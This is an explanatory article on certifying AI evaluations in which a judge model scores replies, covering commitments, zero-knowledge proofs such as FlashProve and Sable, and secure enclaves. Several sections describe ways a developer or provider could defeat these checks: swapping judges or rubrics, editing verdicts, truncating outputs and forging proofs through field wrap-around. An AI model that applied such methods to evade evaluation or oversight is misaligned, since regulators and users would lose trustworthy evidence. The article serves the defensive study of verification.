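# What cryptographic proof can and cannot certify when an AI model is the judge

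## What is claimed when an AI evaluation is certified

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator sends a model a set of prompts, collects the replies and scores them. Developers, customers and governments use the scores to decide whether the model is capable or safe enough for some purpose. A few lines of code can score a multiple-choice test, but free text is harder to score, and evaluators increasingly use a second model, called the judge model, to decide whether each reply is correct, harmful or honest. The judge model uses a rubric, the written instructions on what counts as harmful or correct, and its decision on a single reply is called a verdict.

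Outsiders mostly have to take the resulting scores on trust. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that nobody outside a laboratory can confirm that the inspector tested the same system they use, or that the transcript of the test is complete. An attestation supplies some of the missing evidence by using a mathematical proof, a signature or secure hardware to provide a checkable record that a stated computation took place. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built attestations showing that a model with secret weights (the learned numbers that make it up) had reached a stated score on a public dataset. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a trial of evaluations inside "cryptographically secure environments". NIST's *Towards Best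 Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call from the US standards institute for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

### Why a model does the judging

People could read the replies instead. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, gives scale and consistency as the attractions of automatic grading in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). An automatic grader, often a language model, can get through a very large number of replies and apply the same rubric to every model under comparison. The guidance also notes that some questions have many acceptable answers and no objective marking scheme that a simple program could apply, so graders use rubrics for them.

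Expert labelling is also expensive. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on measuring the reliability of judge models, reports that an expert oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour. At three minutes a reply, labelling 10,000 replies would take 500 hours and cost $250,000, and the evaluator would have to pay again for the next version of the model. Judge models are much cheaper, but they pass some bad replies and flag some good ones. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines nonetheless treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it with rules of thumb.

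### One number and the chain behind it

In a fictional example, a developer sends 10,000 prompts to its new model and gets a reply to each. A judge model applies a fixed rubric to every reply and flags 400 as harmful. The developer publishes "4% harmful" and attaches an attestation.

A reader who relies on that 4% must accept several separate claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

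| Link in the chain | How it could fail | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Which model replied | The developer ran the prompts through a more cautious model than the one it names | Execution |
| Which prompts went in | It left out the 500 prompts most likely to cause trouble | Execution |
| Which judge and rubric | It switched to a laxer rubric after a bad first result | Execution |
| Which verdicts came back | Someone changed flags by hand | Execution |
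| Which counting rule | The judge gave no usable verdict on 1,000 replies and the developer counted them as harmless (400 out of 9,000 would be 4.4%) | Execution |
| Whether the verdicts are true | The judge passed harmful replies, or flagged harmless ones | Semantic |
| Whether the replies resemble real use | Real users ask other things, in longer conversations | Transfer |

The execution claim is that a computer ran this judge with this rubric on these inputs and got these verdicts. The inputs are the 10,000 replies, and an attestation that covers only the judge does not show where they came from. The developer therefore also needs a claim that the tested model's named weights produced these replies to these prompts, and another that the percentage was calculated correctly from the verdicts. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method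 for the claim about the tested model, in which a provider first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

For a single reply the execution claim fits in one line. Let x be the reply, r the rubric, y the verdict, and J the judge model with its weights and any random choices held fixed. The claim is

y = J(x, r).

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models with public weights, gives the general form of the claim: the output equals a fixed function of the weights, the prompt and a random seed that the server did not choose. In the line above, J includes the weights and the seed.

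The semantic claim is that the verdicts are true. Write H(x) for the reference label, the answer that evaluators take as true for that reply, usually after qualified people have settled it. The claim is then

y = H(x).

Suppose that one of the 10,000 replies is a short story whose hero prepares a poison, with quantities and steps that would work. The judge returns "harmless", but a panel of toxicologists labels the reply "harmful". The equation y = J(x, r) still holds, because the judge does compute "harmless" from this reply and rubric, and any proof of it will pass, even though y = H(x) fails. Similarly, a program that returns "harmless" for every input would let the developer publish "0% harmful" with a valid proof. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) calls this gap a semantic mismatch, in which a language model correctly computes a confident but false answer that then passes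 verification.

The same gap affects the published total. If the judge flagged *a* harmless replies by mistake and missed *b* harmful ones, the true number of harmful replies is 400 − *a* + *b*. The attestation establishes the 400 but not *a* or *b*. With *a* at 100 and *b* at 300, the true figure is 600 replies, or 6%. If *a* and *b* are equal, the published total is correct even though many individual verdicts can be wrong.

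A verdict can be false because the judge misread a sound rubric, or because it correctly followed a flawed one, such as a rubric whose author never considered poison recipes in fiction. Evaluators treat the second problem as one of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. There is also some doubt about H. Researchers have long treated human evaluation as the gold standard, yet *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) finds little agreement on what constitutes human judgement or how to collect it. When competent people disagree about a reply, the value of y = H(x) is not settled until someone chooses a procedure for producing the label.

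The transfer claim is that what held in the evaluation holds for the model people use. Part of the claim is that the tested and served models are the same. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator has no way to confirm this. Cryptography can help with that part. The rest concerns how the model behaves on prompts that nobody tested. The Network's guidance uses the term external validity for whether results from test conditions generalise to real ones. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test.

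### The tools, and what each shows about the 4%

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public function computes from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the developer publishes the hash of the file of 10,000 replies, an auditor who later receives the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the file is the same, but this is no evidence of how the replies were produced.

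A commitment is a short fingerprint of data or model weights, published in advance, that fixes them without revealing them. A bare hash of a short rubric would let people test guesses at its wording, so commitments to secret material mix in a random value. If the developer commits to the tested model, the judge, the rubric and the prompts before the run, it can no longer switch to a more lenient rubric after a first result of 9%. But it could still have tried several rubrics in private and committed to the most lenient one.

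A digital signature, made with a secret key, lets anyone with the matching public key check who signed a message and whether anyone has altered it since. A signature on "4% harmful" shows that the developer issued that statement, but not that the number is true.

An append-only log is a public record that people can add to, but whose entries they cannot change or remove undetected. This is relevant to Tang's worry about complete transcripts, because if the developer has to log each run before knowing the result, readers can see that the published 4% came from the third attempt. Readers still can't see unlogged runs, so the log helps only if some rule or mechanism ensures that every run is logged.

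A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly, and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. In the example, the developer would prove that the judge and rubric behind the published commitments flag exactly 400 of these 10,000 replies, while keeping the judge's weights and the rubric to itself. Three properties define such a proof:

- Completeness: if the committed judge did flag 400 replies and the developer follows the procedure, the proof passes.
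- Soundness: a false statement passes only with negligible probability. If the judge in fact flagged 900, the developer cannot produce a passing proof of 400 except by absurd luck. For the interactive form of Sable, Solberg puts the soundness error at 2⁻¹⁰³, about one in ten million trillion trillion, under stated cryptographic assumptions.
- Zero knowledge: a reader who checks the proof learns that the statement is true and gains no other information about the secrets.

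A proof system can have soundness without zero knowledge. Sable, for example, leaks a little about the weights with each proof, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, was designed to have all three properties. Help Net Security reports that its team proved them for the protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. Both systems need many times as much computing as the model itself.

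In the definition of soundness, a "false statement" means a false statement about the computation. A sound proof can therefore establish that the committed judge flagged 400 replies, but not that 400 of the replies are harmful.

A trusted execution environment reaches a similar end through hardware. It is an isolated part of a processor whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. The chip hashes the code it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A remote party then checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. Everyone involved has to trust the manufacturer. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run whole evaluations this way. The model's owner and the auditor each load their encrypted material, and the chip's signature binds the hashes of the model, test code and dataset to one aggregate result. In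 the running example, that result would be the 4%, and the hashed material would include the judge and its rubric.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) combines most of these parts in a design close to the running example. A public agency uses a language model to help score grant applications and keeps the rubric secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to it. For each application, the secure hardware signs a bundle containing a hash of the submitted file, a hash of the cleaned text that the model read, a measurement of the model and rubric, the time, and the scores. The bundle goes into an append-only log. An auditor compares it with a public list of approved hashes, which the agency signed when it adopted the policy. The same design would be an attested judge if the model read a chatbot's reply instead of an application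 and gave a verdict instead of scores.

Bicakci writes, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." A badly trained model passes every check as long as it is the approved one, and so does a rubric that favours a certain style of proposal. South and colleagues, who use cryptographic proofs instead of hardware, likewise call their own attestations "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

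### Where trust could rest

Researchers disagree about which link in the chain most deserves the effort, and five positions recur.

- Prove the judge's whole computation, because a cryptographic proof, as Solberg argues, lets anyone check the result at any later time without the weights and without trusting a chip maker.
- Accept cheaper evidence that the computation took place, from secure hardware, from repeated runs, or from the spot checks and comparisons of internal activations that *DiFR* (2025) surveys.
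- Leave the judge's computation unproved and prove only the rules around it, such as which verdicts counted, in what order and against which threshold.
- Replace the judge, where possible, with a formal check, a test that a fixed program can decide without a learned model, so that the proof concerns a specification (the exact written condition at issue), as Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes for the actions of AI agents.
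- Rely on the judge's measured record against human labels, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to establish on a representative sample whenever they automate scoring.

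## The case for proving the judge's whole computation

The developer that publishes "4% harmful" usually picks the judge, runs it and counts the verdicts, and it gains from a low number. Outsiders can't repeat the run because the developer keeps the weights secret, and they can't spot a substitution by reading the output. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money behind an interface: use a smaller model, round the weights more coarsely than advertised, skip layers, shorten the input or return a cached answer to a similar request. According to Song, the text alone does not reveal these changes if the provider makes them only occasionally. A judge's output is even shorter, often a single word, and a reader can't tell from the word "harmless" whether the judge was strict or lax.

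People who want to prove the whole computation conclude that readers should not have to trust the developer on these points. Once the developer has committed to a judge, it should be unable to publish a verdict that this judge did not give. A proof ensures this whether the developer swaps the judge, edits flags by hand or miscounts. One proof also serves readers who distrust each other, such as a regulator and a rival company, because each can check it alone. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic's technical report suggests using FlashProve proofs in a similar way, to show that a particular model produced a safety analysis.

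The case for proving the whole computation is especially strong when the model is a judge. A verdict depends on every layer, and a developer who wants a better score only has to change one word per reply. A check that covered 99% of the arithmetic but skipped the final choice between "harmful" and "harmless" would miss the step a developer would have most reason to attack.

### From a judge call to a set of equations

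A judge model computes its verdict from its input through a very long series of multiplications and additions, with a few other operations in between. Proving that it did so correctly takes five steps.

1. The developer converts the judge's weights to integers and publishes a commitment to them. Sable and FlashProve both build commitments from Merkle trees. A Merkle tree hashes small pieces of a file, then hashes the results together in groups, and so on until a single hash remains.
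2. The judge reads the rubric and the reply and gives its verdict. The proving software records every intermediate number along the way, and this record is the trace.
3. The software expresses each layer as equations between numbers in the trace. The numbers belong to a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with results wrapping round at p. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 60 = 19.
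4. The developer commits to the trace and then answers random challenges about the equations.
5. The reader checks the answers against the commitments, the judge's input and the verdict.

The reader can't check the equations one at a time. Solberg puts the trace for one sequence of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) at about 600 billion numbers on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. That is too many to fit in the memory of the GPU or of the machine around it. Proof systems therefore rely on random tests that a false trace has almost no chance of passing.

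### Checking a product without repeating it

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found that checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing it.

Suppose one layer of the judge multiplies a weight matrix A by a matrix B of intermediate values. A has rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 0) and (1, 6). The true product AB has rows (11, 6) and (19, 24). A dishonest developer claims the product is a matrix C with rows (11, 6) and (19, 25).

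The checker picks a random vector r, say (3, 7), and multiplies it through both sides:

- Br = (15, 45), and so A(Br) = (75, 225).
- Cr = (75, 232).

If C were the true product, the two results would agree for every r, because A(Br) = (AB)r. Here 225 and 232 differ, so the checker rejects C without having multiplied A by B. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, computing the product the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes three matrix-times-vector products, or about 50 million multiplications.

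A wrong C can still pass if the checker draws an unlucky r. In the example, C has a single error of 1 in its bottom right entry, and the check misses it only if the second entry of r is 0. The developer could try to make two errors cancel by claiming (20, 23) as the second row. The errors would then be +1 and −1, which cancel whenever the two entries of r are equal. In general, for any wrong entry in C, once the checker has drawn every entry of r except the one that multiplies it, exactly one value of that remaining entry makes the errors in the row cancel. If the checker draws each entry from p possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p.

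Modulo 101, that would be almost 1%, which is far too high. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and draws the challenges for its equations from a larger field built on it, with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

The developer must also commit to C before it learns r. If it knew that r would be (3, 7), it could claim (26, 21) as the second row. The errors would then be +7 and −3, and 7 × 3 − 3 × 7 = 0, so the check would pass. In an interactive proof, the checker sends r only after receiving the commitment to C. A published proof has no live checker, so the software computes r by hashing the commitment and everything else sent so far, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. Any change to C then changes r unpredictably. A developer could still try a huge number of false matrices, hoping for an r that lets one pass, which is one reason the fields have to be so large.

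### What sum-check and lookups add

Freivalds' check requires the checker to have A, B and C. Someone reading the 4% figure has none of them, because A contains the secret weights, and B and C are part of a trace too big to send. The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, removes the need to have them. It reduces a claim about a very long sum to a claim about a single value at a random point, and the developer can prove that value from its commitment.

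The four entries of AB above are enough to show how it works. The formula f(x, y) = 11 + 8x − 5y + 10xy encodes them, since it gives 11, 6, 19 and 24 at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The developer has committed to f and claims, correctly, that the four values add up to 60.

1. The developer adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) while leaving x open, and sends the result, 17 + 26x. The reader sets x to 0 and then to 1, gets 17 and 43, and confirms that they add up to 60.
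2. The reader picks a random x, say 4. The line gives 121 there.
3. The developer sends f(4, y), which is 43 + 35y. The reader confirms that its values at 0 and 1, 43 and 78, add up to 121, and picks a random y, say 2. The line gives 113.
4. The developer opens its commitment at the single point (4, 2). The true value of f there is 113, so the reader accepts.

If the developer claimed 61, it would have to send a false line in the first step, because the values of the true line add up to 60. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random x almost always lands where the false line is wrong. That leaves the developer with a new false claim, which fails the check against the commitment in the last step. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a trillion terms takes about 40 rounds.

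Each entry of a matrix product AB is a sum of products, each multiplying an entry from a row of A by the matching entry from a column of B. Sum-check can therefore reduce a claim about the whole product to claims about one value derived from A and one derived from B. The verifier can check the value from A against the commitment to the weights. The claim about the value from B becomes a claim about the previous layer, and Sable repeats this process from the verdict back to the input text.

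Some steps in a language model are not sums or products. The softmax function, which turns scores into proportions, uses exponentials, which are awkward to express as equations in a finite field. Designers replace such steps with a precomputed table of inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that every pair it used appears in the table. Sable uses a lookup argument called LogUp, in which the reader picks a random number Z. The developer then shows that the sum of 1/(Z − a) over every value a that it looked up equals the same kind of sum over the table, with each table entry counted as often as the model used it. A value from outside the table adds an unmatched term to the first sum, so the two sums differ except with tiny probability.

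But these counts also wrap round at p, so a forged value that appears exactly p times has a count of zero and disappears from the equation. This could happen in Sable, where a 16,384-token sequence needs about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Solberg splits the lookups into batches of about a billion, too few for any count to reach p.

### From small networks to a 400-billion-parameter model

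In 2024, South and colleagues were the first to apply such proofs to evaluation in general. They used ezkl, a tool that compiles a neural network into equations for a general-purpose proof system. They joined the proved score to a hash of the weights, so that a later user could ask for a proof that a live answer came from weights with the same hash. Their models were small by today's standards, and the speed of their proofs is now mainly of historical interest, but certifying a judge would still require the same form of attestation.

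Researchers built later systems around the structure of language models. Solberg's survey of earlier work mentions zkLLM, a 2024 system that proved each inference in under fifteen minutes for models of up to 13 billion parameters. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) set out to prove language-model inference from end to end.

FlashProve, from November 2026, handles a far larger model than zkLLM did. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only part of the network, about 17 billion parameters. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Infobae repeats Anthropic's comparison with VerInf, an earlier system that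 took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, a task that would take FlashProve about nine seconds.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Tokens in one proof | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| GPU time per proof | About 9 seconds | 92.5 seconds |
| Size of proof | 18.78 MB | About 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one processor core |
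| GPU time compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overheads in the table are not directly comparable. Anthropic measured FlashProve against vLLM, a widely used serving program, on eight H100s, while Solberg measured Sable against a serving program written for the same integer model.

A company called Attestable also claims practical speeds. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, it announced $20 million of funding in August 2026 and said that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been considered impossible until it solved the problem. Anthropic's report, according to Infobae, cites Attestable's figure of 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model and notes that the company has not published its code. The figure is the seller's own claim, and even if it is right, outsiders can't tell how hard it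 would be to get a false statement past the verifier. A proof is worth having only if that is hard to do.

### What 10,000 proved verdicts would cost

Suppose each judge call in the running example, including the rubric, reply and verdict, is 1,024 tokens long. The 10,000 calls total 10.24 million tokens, and at FlashProve's speed one H100 would prove them in about 26 hours. Before that, the developer would spend about 39 minutes committing to the judge's weights, a step that covers roughly 16 million requests. The proofs would take up 188 GB. Without proofs, the same calls would need only about 20 minutes of GPU time.

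Checking all 10,000 proofs one after another, at 17 seconds each, would take 47 hours. Each of those checks uses 24 threads, but a single thread takes only 21 seconds. If memory allows, the same machine could therefore check 24 proofs at once and finish in about two and a half hours. A reader could also check just a random sample. If 100 of the 10,000 verdicts had no valid proof, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of about 95%.

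Longer inputs cost more to prove, but a large developer could still afford them. Solberg estimates that a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Ten thousand such proofs would cost $640, take 257 GPU-hours and fill about 1.4 terabytes. Expert labels for the same number of replies would cost $250,000 at the oncologist's rate given earlier. Defenders of full proofs can fairly argue that the overhead matters much less for evaluation than for everyday chat, because a chat provider would incur it on every request, whereas an evaluator incurs it once for each version of the model.

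Judging also suits the present systems better than chat does. Under FlashProve's default policy, a proof checks a single token, the one the model scores highest given all the preceding text. This is enough for a one-word verdict but a poor guarantee for a long answer. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the reader would want every token checked. FlashProve has an optional policy that covers every token of a reply, and Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers measured no difference in speed. But this policy uses a looser test, which accepts some tokens other than the model's top choice.

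Some of FlashProve's limits would affect evaluators immediately. It works only with mixture-of-experts models and handles at most 1,024 tokens, too few for a detailed rubric and a long conversation. It hides the weights but not the prompt, so anyone reading a proof sees the rubric and the replies, including any working poison recipe. That may be acceptable for an auditor bound to secrecy, but not for the general public. These figures also cover only the judge. Proving the computation of the model that wrote the replies would roughly double the work if the two models are of similar size.

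### What a passing proof leaves to trust

A commitment is a string of characters that doesn't identify the model it was made from. A developer could publish a commitment to a much laxer model and say that it belongs to a well-known safety judge, and the proofs would still show that every verdict came from the committed weights. Ticong makes this point about customers of AI services, who have to get the commitment from another party that vouches for it, because the service itself is under suspicion.

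If the judge's weights are public, it is easy to check what the commitment contains, at least in Sable, where anyone can recompute the commitment from the published file. FlashProve mixes random values into its commitment to hide the weights, so outsiders can't recompute it, and someone with access to the secret judge has to confirm what it contains. The defenders answer that an auditor can do this once, before the evaluation, and that the proofs then show that the judge the auditor inspected produced all 10,000 verdicts. This is a real gain, but readers still have to trust the auditor.

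The reader also has to know which part of the output a proof covers. Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts a reply cut short as if it were a complete, shorter reply. A judge might write, "The story looks harmless at first, but the quantities are real, so the verdict is harmful." If the developer cuts the text after the fourth word and a script searches it for the word "harmless", the script will record the wrong verdict even though the proof is valid. Sable's proofs prevent this because they also cover the rule for when the model stops. With FlashProve, the evaluator could require the judge to give its verdict in a fixed position and reject any reply that doesn't.

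FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in the Lean proof assistant, and running code. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the three agree, and someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check. The formal proofs cover a slow verifier written in Lean, but everyday users would run a fast one written in C++. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence against ordinary mistakes but weaker evidence against a forgery that an expert designed to exploit a difference between them.

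Anthropic has not formally verified the prover at all. This hardly affects whether the 4% figure can be trusted, because soundness depends on the verifier, and a correct verifier rejects any invalid proof a faulty prover produces. It matters a great deal for secrecy, however, because a faulty prover could leak the judge's weights into a proof that passes.

Errors in the equations can be hard to notice. Suppose a proof has to show that the judge scored "harmless" at least as high as "harmful". A finite field has no negative numbers, so a designer working modulo 101 might ask the developer to show that the "harmless" score minus the "harmful" score lies between 0 and 50. Now suppose "harmless" scores 10 and "harmful" scores 90. The difference is −80, which is 21 modulo 101. That is within the permitted range, so the proof passes even though the judge preferred "harmful". The designer should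 also have required both scores to be between 0 and 50, because a negative difference would then fall between 51 and 100 and fail.

Honest users would never discover this mistake, since honest proofs pass with or without the missing condition. Solberg tested for it by building forgeries. In one test on a small model, the verifier rejected a forged proof that relied on wrap-around, but accepted the same proof after the relevant bound was removed from the software. Another forgery changed every token the model generated, and would have passed if one equation had been written slightly differently. Sable's paper gives an explicit bound for each type of equation and a proof that none of them can wrap. Readers who don't work through the mathematics have to trust that others have, and that the code matches it.

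An evaluator could avoid writing special equations for each model by using a zkVM, a virtual machine that can prove its own runs. The evaluator compiles the judge into ordinary processor instructions, and the zkVM proves that it carried them out. *SP1 Lean* describes an effort to verify SP1, a zkVM made by the company Succinct. The project takes the equations that SP1 enforces for each kind of instruction and proves in Lean that any numbers satisfying them give the correct result. This rules out the wrap-around mistake for the instructions it covers. The proof does not cover the compiler that translated the judge into instructions or the cryptography that surrounds the equations.

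Formal verification also can't confirm that a formal statement matches what people meant by it, and more verification won't remove that limit. According to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company wanted a machine-checked proof for VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to existing proof systems, because VEIL's security rested on about 30 pages of delicate argument that had not been peer reviewed. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the intended one.

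Defenders reply that these worries concern public objects. The verifier, the Lean statements and the equations are open to anyone, every evaluation uses the same verifier, and anyone can fix a flaw once one expert finds it. The developer's private run of a judge has none of these advantages. I find this persuasive about where errors are likely to be found, but it assumes that experts actually look, and Ticong notes that FlashProve's code is described in its repository as an unmaintained research artefact.

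A developer with a private judge would have to consider that proofs can still leak information about the model. Each Sable proof leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover them. Two evaluations of 10,000 replies each would exceed that number. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could also leak information about the weights.

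### The integer judge and the ordinary judge

Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers after almost every operation. The rounding depends on the order of the operations, and that order can change with the software or the number of requests the machine handles at once. The same judge can therefore give slightly different scores to the same reply on different runs, and occasionally a different verdict. A proof needs a function with exactly one correct output, so FlashProve and Sable both replace the model with an integer version that fixes every rounding step.

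The integer version is a slightly different model. Ticong reports that when Anthropic's researchers scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point runs, none matched the integer model's top choice at every position. A low rate of difference per position can produce this result. Solberg cites FlashProve's own measurements on two sets of text, in which the integer model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times if the differences are independent. A one-word verdict has only one position where the models can differ. But if 1% of the 10,000 verdicts in the example changed, that would be 100 verdicts, equal to a quarter of the 400 flags.

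Song regards the integer model as the basic weakness of systems like FlashProve, because an honest provider that serves the ordinary model sometimes cannot produce a proof. FlashProve-Next keeps the floating-point model. The provider records the computation as it runs, then proves that randomly chosen blocks of it are correct to within the rounding error allowed for the operation. In tests on five models, the method rejected none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix arithmetic.

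The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. With the default settings, the guarantee in Song's scheme applies only if at least half of the computation is bad or at least half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. Each random sample then misses the problem with a probability of at most one half, so 105 samples all miss it with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. This leaves a wide safety margin even if a provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts.

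These thresholds are a reasonable defence against a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model, since that makes nearly all of the computation wrong, but a poor one against a developer that wants a lower harm score. If the judge writes 199 tokens of reasoning and then a one-token verdict, changing the verdict alters only 0.5% of the tokens. Song acknowledges that the scheme does not protect against small changes to the output once the provider has run the full computation. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, more than six times the proving work, and would still not protect the verdict. If the judge answers in a single word with no reasoning, that word is the whole output, and the guarantee does apply.

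Defenders of exact proofs have a simpler answer, which is for the evaluator to make the integer version the official judge. The proof then covers the computation that produced the 4%. This works better for judges than for chat services, because nobody is used to the judge's writing style and no customer is paying for the floating-point original, so little is lost by switching. The integer version need not be slow, either. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B generates text about as fast as a standard 8-bit version on a single request, and at 79% of that version's speed with 32 requests at once.

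The integer judge may still behave differently from the original in ways that affect scoring. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose one-letter answers resemble verdicts, Solberg's integer version of Qwen3-32B scored 80.4%, compared with 81.8% for the 16-bit original. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, the integer version began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a rambling step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. A judge whose style changed in the same way might run out of space more often before giving a verdict, and the evaluator would have to decide how to count those replies. The evaluator therefore has to measure the integer judge's error rate against human labels separately, rather than reuse the rate measured on the original.

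## The case for secure hardware, repeated runs and spot checks

A full proof needs an integer version of the judge, and FlashProve also limits the judge to one type of architecture and 1,024 tokens. A developer whose judge doesn't fit will probably publish its 4% with no evidence at all. Supporters of less demanding methods would rather have weaker evidence that developers will supply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why weaker evidence can be enough. A provider that cheats routinely will eventually fail a check, even if each check has only a modest chance of catching it. And a provider that faces a heavy penalty won't accept even a small risk of being caught. The second reason holds only if somebody can impose the penalty, which few evaluators can do today.

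The overhead of cryptographic proofs was a stronger argument for these alternatives a year or two ago. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a proof takes at least 10,000 times the computing resources of running the model, while FlashProve and Sable need less than 100 times. But secure hardware now adds only a few per cent, and it can run the developer's existing judge in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

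### How an enclave signs a score

Schnabl and colleagues designed the Attestable Audit for a model provider that won't reveal its weights and an auditor that won't reveal its test questions. Both load their data into an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment.

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs a hash of the image together with the public key.
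2. The provider and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with that of the image they have inspected. If both match, they know that the secret key exists only inside an enclave running that software.
3. The auditor encrypts its test code and dataset with the enclave's key, and the provider does the same with its weights. The machine's operator sees only encrypted files.
4. The enclave decrypts the files and runs the test code in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which the code can't interfere with the rest of the enclave.
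5. The test code outputs a single total. The chip signs a statement that links this total to the hashes of the weights, code and dataset, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
6. When the provider later serves the model, a new enclave fetches the signed result, hashes the weights that the provider loads, and shuts down if the hash is wrong. Each user receives a signature that links the prompt, the reply, the model and the audit result.

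The last step gives users evidence that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested, which a signed score alone does not provide. For the fifth step, the paper's text describes a signature that binds the result, but its pseudocode passes only the two hashes to the signing function. Code that followed the pseudocode literally would let someone attach a different total to a valid signature.

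The design also has an optional first stage for models that are too big for the enclave. An enclave compresses the model by rounding its weights to fewer bits, then signs a statement linking the original to the compressed version. The provider can then serve the original, relying on an audit of the compressed version. The signature shows that the compressed version came from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

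### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon Web Services (AWS) enclaves, which had no GPU. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, after rounding the weights to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and repeated the tests on ordinary machines for comparison.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU | Toxic replies |
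|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the same four cores without one. It slowed the model by only a tenth, and most of the extra cost came from having to rent a machine twice as large. The lack of a GPU added far more to the cost, since a processor without an enclave cost about 21.7 times as much per token as the GPU. The two factors multiply, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's conclusion gives 21.7 for this comparison, but that figure leaves out the cost of the enclave.

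At 1.84 tokens a second, the prototype would take about 64 days to process the 10.24 million tokens in the running example. It also cost more than a full proof does now. Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token proof is about $1.56 per 100,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of the enclave's price, though the models and workloads were different. The argument that secure hardware is cheaper therefore depends on enclaves that include a GPU.

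### What the signature covers when a classifier does the scoring

A few lines of code can score the multiple-choice test by comparing the model's letter with the correct one, and the signature covers those lines. The toxicity score needs a judge. In a separate test outside the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues used a classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model, and it flagged 12 of the 4-bit model's 500 replies (2.4%). They don't say whether the classifier ran inside the enclave during the audit itself.

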